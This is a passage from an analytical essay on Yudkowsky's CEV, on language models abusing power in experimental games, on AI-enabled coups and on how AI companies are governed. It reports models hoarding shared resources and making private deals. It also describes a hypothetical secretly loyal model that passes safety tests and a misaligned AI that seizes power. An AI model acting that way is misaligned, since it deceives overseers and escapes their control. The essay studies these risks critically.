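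Yudkowsky's question shows that a builder can't escape responsibility by declining to choose, but not that CEV is the right choice. Hanson's caution is also a reasonable answer. Yudkowsky himself said that anyone who did nothing because he didn't trust himself not to destroy the world "did the right thing". His thought experiment also assumes perfectly precise power, whereas real builders would have imperfect tools and the corrupted hardware he had warned about in October.

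### Could power corrupt the AI itself?

CEV moves power from the builders to an AI, which is an improvement only if power doesn't corrupt the AI. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky wrote that power would no more corrupt a Friendly AI than make it bleed. Humans evolved the brain circuits that make power enjoyable, and those circuits would not appear in a program by chance.

That is a good argument about the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, whose makers understand and design its goals. The leading AI systems today are language models. Developers train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly written by humans, and then train it further to be useful. Such a model has no ancestors, but either stage of training could lead it to abuse power. The text describes many kings, party bosses and crooked officials, and the model might behave like them when somebody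 puts it in charge. The further training could also reward exploiting others, much as natural selection may have done.

Researchers have begun to test this with games in which one model has power over others. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a simulated fund of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the fund doubled before the next round, up to the original $120, so together they could take $60 each round without shrinking the fund. In some games one copy moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. This copy was either a "boss", which could take at most $30 like everyone else, or a "king", which could take everything left.

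| Model | Equal players | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of games in which the fund lasted all twelve rounds. GPT-5 did well with a boss and failed every time with a king. This suggests that unchecked power did harm, but a greedy king may not be the whole explanation, because there were only five games of each kind and in both roles GPT-5 took nearly the same average share of what the others left.

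A player who took an extra $3 from the fund gained $1 directly and lost 75 cents from its quarter share of what remained, so it came out 25 cents ahead while the other three lost $2.25 between them. Emptying the fund therefore brought a small immediate gain but ended the game. With a king, the four copies of GPT-4o-mini earned about $42 in total, compared with an average of $258 each as equals. Even a king who got the whole $42 would have been far better off sharing. In games that lasted to the end, by contrast, GPT-4o and o3 took little as king until the final round and then took a large share, as a patient and selfish player would.

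These two patterns point to different dangers. GPT-4o-mini may simply have played badly, but its conduct also fits imitated corruption, a habit of acting as powerful people do in human writing, whether or not this benefits the AI. An AI could seek power without this habit, as a means to other goals. Almost any goal may be easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so the AI would not have to enjoy power to seek it. Nor would it have to change after gaining power, because it might have behaved well before only while that was useful.

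Yudkowsky had long feared this second danger, and his imaginary AI that hides its plan to make smiley faces is an example of it. His remark about blood offers no reassurance about this danger. In *When "Yang" Goes Wrong*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) thinks the idea that nearly all capable AIs will seek power in harmful ways is one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, though he still finds the risk disturbingly large.

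Incentives affect what models do. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had six models play a game about contributing to a common pot, and in some versions the players elected a manager. When the manager received a salary, every model except GPT-4o started making private deals to win or keep the job. Models also misbehave when they have no power over others. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played games in which acting morally reduced their rewards, and none of them acted morally throughout.

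Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put models in charge of simulated institutions such as a treasury or a parliament and had another model look for abuses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet abused its authority or traded favours in 60% of runs under one form of government and in no runs under another, while a small Qwen model did so in every run under all three forms. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that institutions usually matter more than the choice of model, but that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm them. Their results contradict the second claim, because a larger Qwen model did slightly better than the small one, and Claude, which is far more capable than either, did much better. They compared forms of authority only with one another, so we can't tell how the models would have behaved without any authority.

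The most favourable results come from *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), in which a model divided money with a recipient who had no say. The models tended towards an equal split and were more generous than people. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more selfish. Psychologists and economists have written about this game for decades, so the models may have learned from their training data what a decent answer looks like.

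Yudkowsky's comparison with blood therefore doesn't apply to language models. They can abuse power, and how much they do depends on the model and the rules, as it did with the Swiss students. However, none of these experiments shows a model developing a taste for power by holding it, as Yudkowsky's revolutionary does. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

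### Who controls a limited AI?

Yudkowsky later came to think that CEV was far too difficult for a first attempt. Arbital explains that an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one that does limited tasks, and that even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define precisely. If human-level AI might be 20 years away or less, the page recommends that the first one do limited tasks for its operators and carry out a pivotal act, a single use of powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building a disastrous one. CEV would be the goal of a second AI, once the immediate danger had passed.

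Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it only as a rough measure of the power required.

This plan brings back the problem that CEV was supposed to solve. A limited AI does what its operators tell it, so the outcome depends on their character again. The operators also have the excuses that Yudkowsky ruled out for a holder of unlimited power. They could say they had to watch and restrain other people because someone might be secretly building another AI, and they might well be right.

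Carlsmith asks what else people could do if they were able to burn all the GPUs. He borrows a dilemma from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that central control risks another Stalin, while a world without it falls into destructive competition. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often seems willing to risk Stalin. He also argues that long and bitter experience has taught us to suspect people who seek power for good causes, and that we easily forget this when we think of everybody as agents competing for resources. From that point of view, the only problem with a power-hungry AI is its wrong goals, and a power-hungry human with the right goals seems fine.

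The best reply starts from something Carlsmith concedes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "vulnerable world", in which civilization will be devastated unless it establishes the central control it now lacks. If we live in such a world, refusing to act won't keep us free for long. Suppose a pivotal act would remove the danger of extinction but carry a 50% chance of a lasting tyranny half as bad as extinction. The expected harm from acting is then a quarter of the harm of extinction, so acting is better whenever the chance of extinction would otherwise be above 25%, and Yudkowsky thinks it is much higher.

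The reply is convincing if those numbers are right, but the operators would probably estimate them themselves. The bias that the 2008 essay describes would make the outside danger look larger to them and their own rule look safer. If the true chance of extinction were 20% and they believed it was 60%, they would take power when they should not have.

The operators could reduce the risk of tyranny by carrying out one pivotal act and then stepping back. Arbital suggests that people agree on CEV before anyone knows what it would decide, and set up checks to hold the project to it. That is much better than relying on the operators' good intentions, which any young revolutionary could sincerely offer. But somebody would have to enforce the agreement after the pivotal act, when the operators might have an AI stronger than any government. If nobody could, everyone else would have to hope the operators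 kept their word.

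## Whether the leaders of AI companies can be trusted with decisive power

A handful of companies now say they are building AI that will surpass people at nearly everything, so the operators in Yudkowsky's plan are no longer hypothetical. Some critics fear what the leaders of these companies could do with such a system, while others think nobody could control it well enough to do anything with it. Several leaders respond that careful people should build it first. A growing number of people, including some of the leaders, would rather rely on outside checks than on anyone's character.

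### Power without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, name the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to seize power, along with heads of state and military officials. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to replace the human cooperation it would otherwise need. They point out that even dictators rely on other people today. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders, and either may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because officers would not storm the Russian parliament, whereas an army of obedient machines would not have refused.

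A president or general could order such machines openly. The leader of an AI company could act more quietly, for example by having a model trained to be secretly loyal to him. It would serve its users well and pass every safety test while working for him. Once AI does most of the company's research, he would need few human accomplices, and a secretly loyal model that helped design its successor could pass the loyalty on. Armed forces and ministries that bought the later models would then be installing models that were secretly loyal to him.

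He could also keep the best model to himself. A company might restrict its strongest system to a few executives for good security reasons, and those executives would have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could match. If the model also sped up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside, so the group would not have to defeat a whole army.

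This argument requires only that somebody in a very small group might one day be tempted, so it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's evolutionary account or on any claim about what present leaders want. Its weak point is that developers still struggle to give their models exactly the goals they intend, and a leader who can't make a model reliably honest may not be able to make it reliably loyal either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who attempts such a coup must trust the AI to carry it out, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

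Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several outside parties. They want governments to buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. They also think that powerful people have a selfish reason to agree to these measures now, since none of them knows who would end up on top. Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument to Dennis, who wanted to own the world. Neither argument gives that reason to a leader who is already far enough ahead to know who would win.

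### Leaders who are "not the One Ring"

Yudkowsky himself now has a different worry, because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, including its owners. A chapter of his 2025 book with Soares compares the field to alchemy and examines AI leaders' plans. Elon Musk, for example, hopes to build an AI whose goal is to understand the universe, and which would keep humans around because it finds them interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to give an AI that goal, and that an AI with that goal would find more efficient sources of truth than people.

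In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) says he thinks such plans survive because only people who are blind to the difficulties start AI companies or invest in them. He says that if anyone could talk Musk out of his optimism, Musk wouldn't be running an AI company, and he says the same of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. This process selects for overconfidence rather than for cruelty or greed, so a kind and honest person could easily be among those selected.

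Yudkowsky sees differences among the companies. He told the New York Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack" and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He added that none of this made a difference and that the law should treat them all alike.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think one leader's change of heart would help. If Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. If Google's own founders stopped its AI research, the researchers would go elsewhere and rivals would buy the chips. He made this argument in an essay written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to explain why such attacks are useless as well as wrong. Altman, he wrote, "is not the One Ring", the ring in Tolkien's novel whose destruction brings down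 its maker.

Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. Some critics say this would take a world tyranny. He answers that some people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, and that governments slowed their spread without one. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the nuclear powers kept their own bombs. A treaty on chips would also leave a few governments in charge of the machines, and heads of state are on Davidson's list too. Yudkowsky can accept that risk more easily than most people because he is so sure that the alternative is human extinction. Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, calls its central thesis unproven.

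### "Someone worse will do it"

An early commenter on the 2008 post made the case for careful leaders. If power corrupts everybody, the commenter argued, you might as well take it yourself, since you would be no worse than anyone else and probably a little better for knowing the danger. Another reader replied that refusing power sometimes means nobody gets it. Yudkowsky left no opening for anyone else when he gave up the chance to hurt the reporter, and neither did Washington when he turned down a crown.

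Hanson described the opposite case that December, when Yudkowsky asked him what he would do with unlimited power. He imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. If he believed they could not make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might regard this as an act of war and kill him before he got there.

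An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on his two conditions. Suppose a man has a 30% chance of using decisive power well and his likeliest rival has a 20% chance, while the world has an 80% chance of going well if nobody gets such power. If he takes it, the world's chance is 30%. If he refuses, and his rival takes it with probability *c*, the world's chance is 0.2*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*), or 0.8 − 0.6*c*. He should therefore take it only if *c* is above 83%. But if he overrates himself and puts his own chance at 60%, he will take it whenever *c* is above 33%. A man with corrupted hardware, who also exaggerates his rival's faults and speed, will take power in many situations where he should have tried to make a deal.

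OpenAI began with this kind of reasoning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. By 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm, and Musk wanted to control it. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). All three feared that Hassabis would create one. Sutskever wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive.

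Musk told his OpenAI co-founders that he did not want to control the final AGI. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. Emails between the founders became public in 2024 during that lawsuit, and OpenAI published a selection to support its own side, so they aren't a neutral record. But they show that within two years, people who had joined forces to keep power away from a rival were asking whether they could trust each other with it.

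Dario Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that they had realised at OpenAI that such an important technology had to be built well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

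In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He does not say that Anthropic must win. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

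Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but not the bargain. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. History gives his complaint some support. Fear of Google helped lead to OpenAI, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new company added to the competition, though its founders could sincerely believe that the field needed someone more careful.

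### Checks instead of character

Amodei's September essay raised the question that Karpf (2026) used as his title, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares. He argued that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, we should stop entrusting him with so much power. On this point Karpf is close to Yudkowsky, who had praised the framer of a working constitution above the wisest king.

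OpenAI has already tested one such constitution, under which a nonprofit board controlled the company. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to remove him, but that right had little effect because the staff could take the company's work elsewhere.

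OpenAI's later board hired a law firm to investigate. The firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman was dismissed because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety or finances, and that his conduct had not required it. The previous board may therefore have been wrong to fire him, but its power to do so still looks like a weak check, because the staff's threat would have worked just as well against a board with a better case. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist that May that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

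Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the company's directors and can remove them, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. A safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained promises from the company, which give them some influence over its conduct. But the foundation and the company began with nearly the same directors, and the staff can still threaten to leave.

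Anthropic divides control differently. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders have 50.1% of the vote on most other matters under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public.

This protects the company from shareholders who might want it to cut corners, but it also means that shareholders can't restrain the founders. The trust could restrain them by electing directors willing to dismiss a chief executive, but nobody has yet seen it try, and the company can amend the trust's powers. The OpenAI case is also a reason to ask how employees would respond to a dismissal. Neither company's arrangement would reveal a secret loyalty, because a board can only vote on what it knows about.

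Outside inspectors might do better, and Amodei now wants the law to require them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he proposes companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. The power to block training and internal use matters most for AI-enabled coups, since a leader who wanted exclusive access would not need to release anything.

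Amodei would also make companies wait before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

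David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because big companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. The cost is a fair concern, though a law could exempt small models. A president could also use the power to block training against companies he dislikes and spare his friends. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, which would help where courts and the legislature still check the president.

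Many people do not believe that Anthropic means to restrain itself. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power. They also say Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories. Soares signed the statement, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

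The main evidence about the pledges is in Constantin (2026), *'Not a safe AI company'*, which reports that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, defended the decision to TIME, saying that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors went ahead. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On self-serving regulation, he wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and would not let compliance shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who does not admire the company's strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points.

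### Where the positions part

Davidson and Yudkowsky seem to contradict each other, since a leader can't stage a coup with an AI that nobody controls, but they may be describing different stages of AI development. A coup might require only a system that beats top experts at a few things, such as hacking and strategy, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system far more capable than humans. A company could control the weaker system for a while and then lose control of its successor, though in a hard takeoff that period of control might be very short.

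The evidence on whether AI can be controlled is mixed. Today's models mostly do what their operators ask, which supports Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small, but this is weak evidence about how a system that could recognize every test would behave. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

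Yudkowsky agrees with his critics that if one leader or researcher quits, others will carry on. He denies that this justifies joining them, because it makes no difference who builds an AI that nobody can control. For anyone less certain that AI will be uncontrollable, Hanson's condition about a deal becomes decisive. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and Washington and Beijing have set up a hotline for AI incidents. These are signs that the rivals for this power can at least talk to each other. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

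The record on promises that are hard to keep gives less support to relying on leaders' character. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone when keeping it might have meant falling behind, and OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision when the staff and the biggest investor opposed it. Neither case proves bad faith. Kaplan's reason may even be correct, but it applies to almost any promise that a company makes by itself in a race. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is some evidence for trusting character, since it presumably costs money, but the delay is short and the company could end it at any time. A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind his company even if he changed his mind or left, but Congress has not yet passed one.
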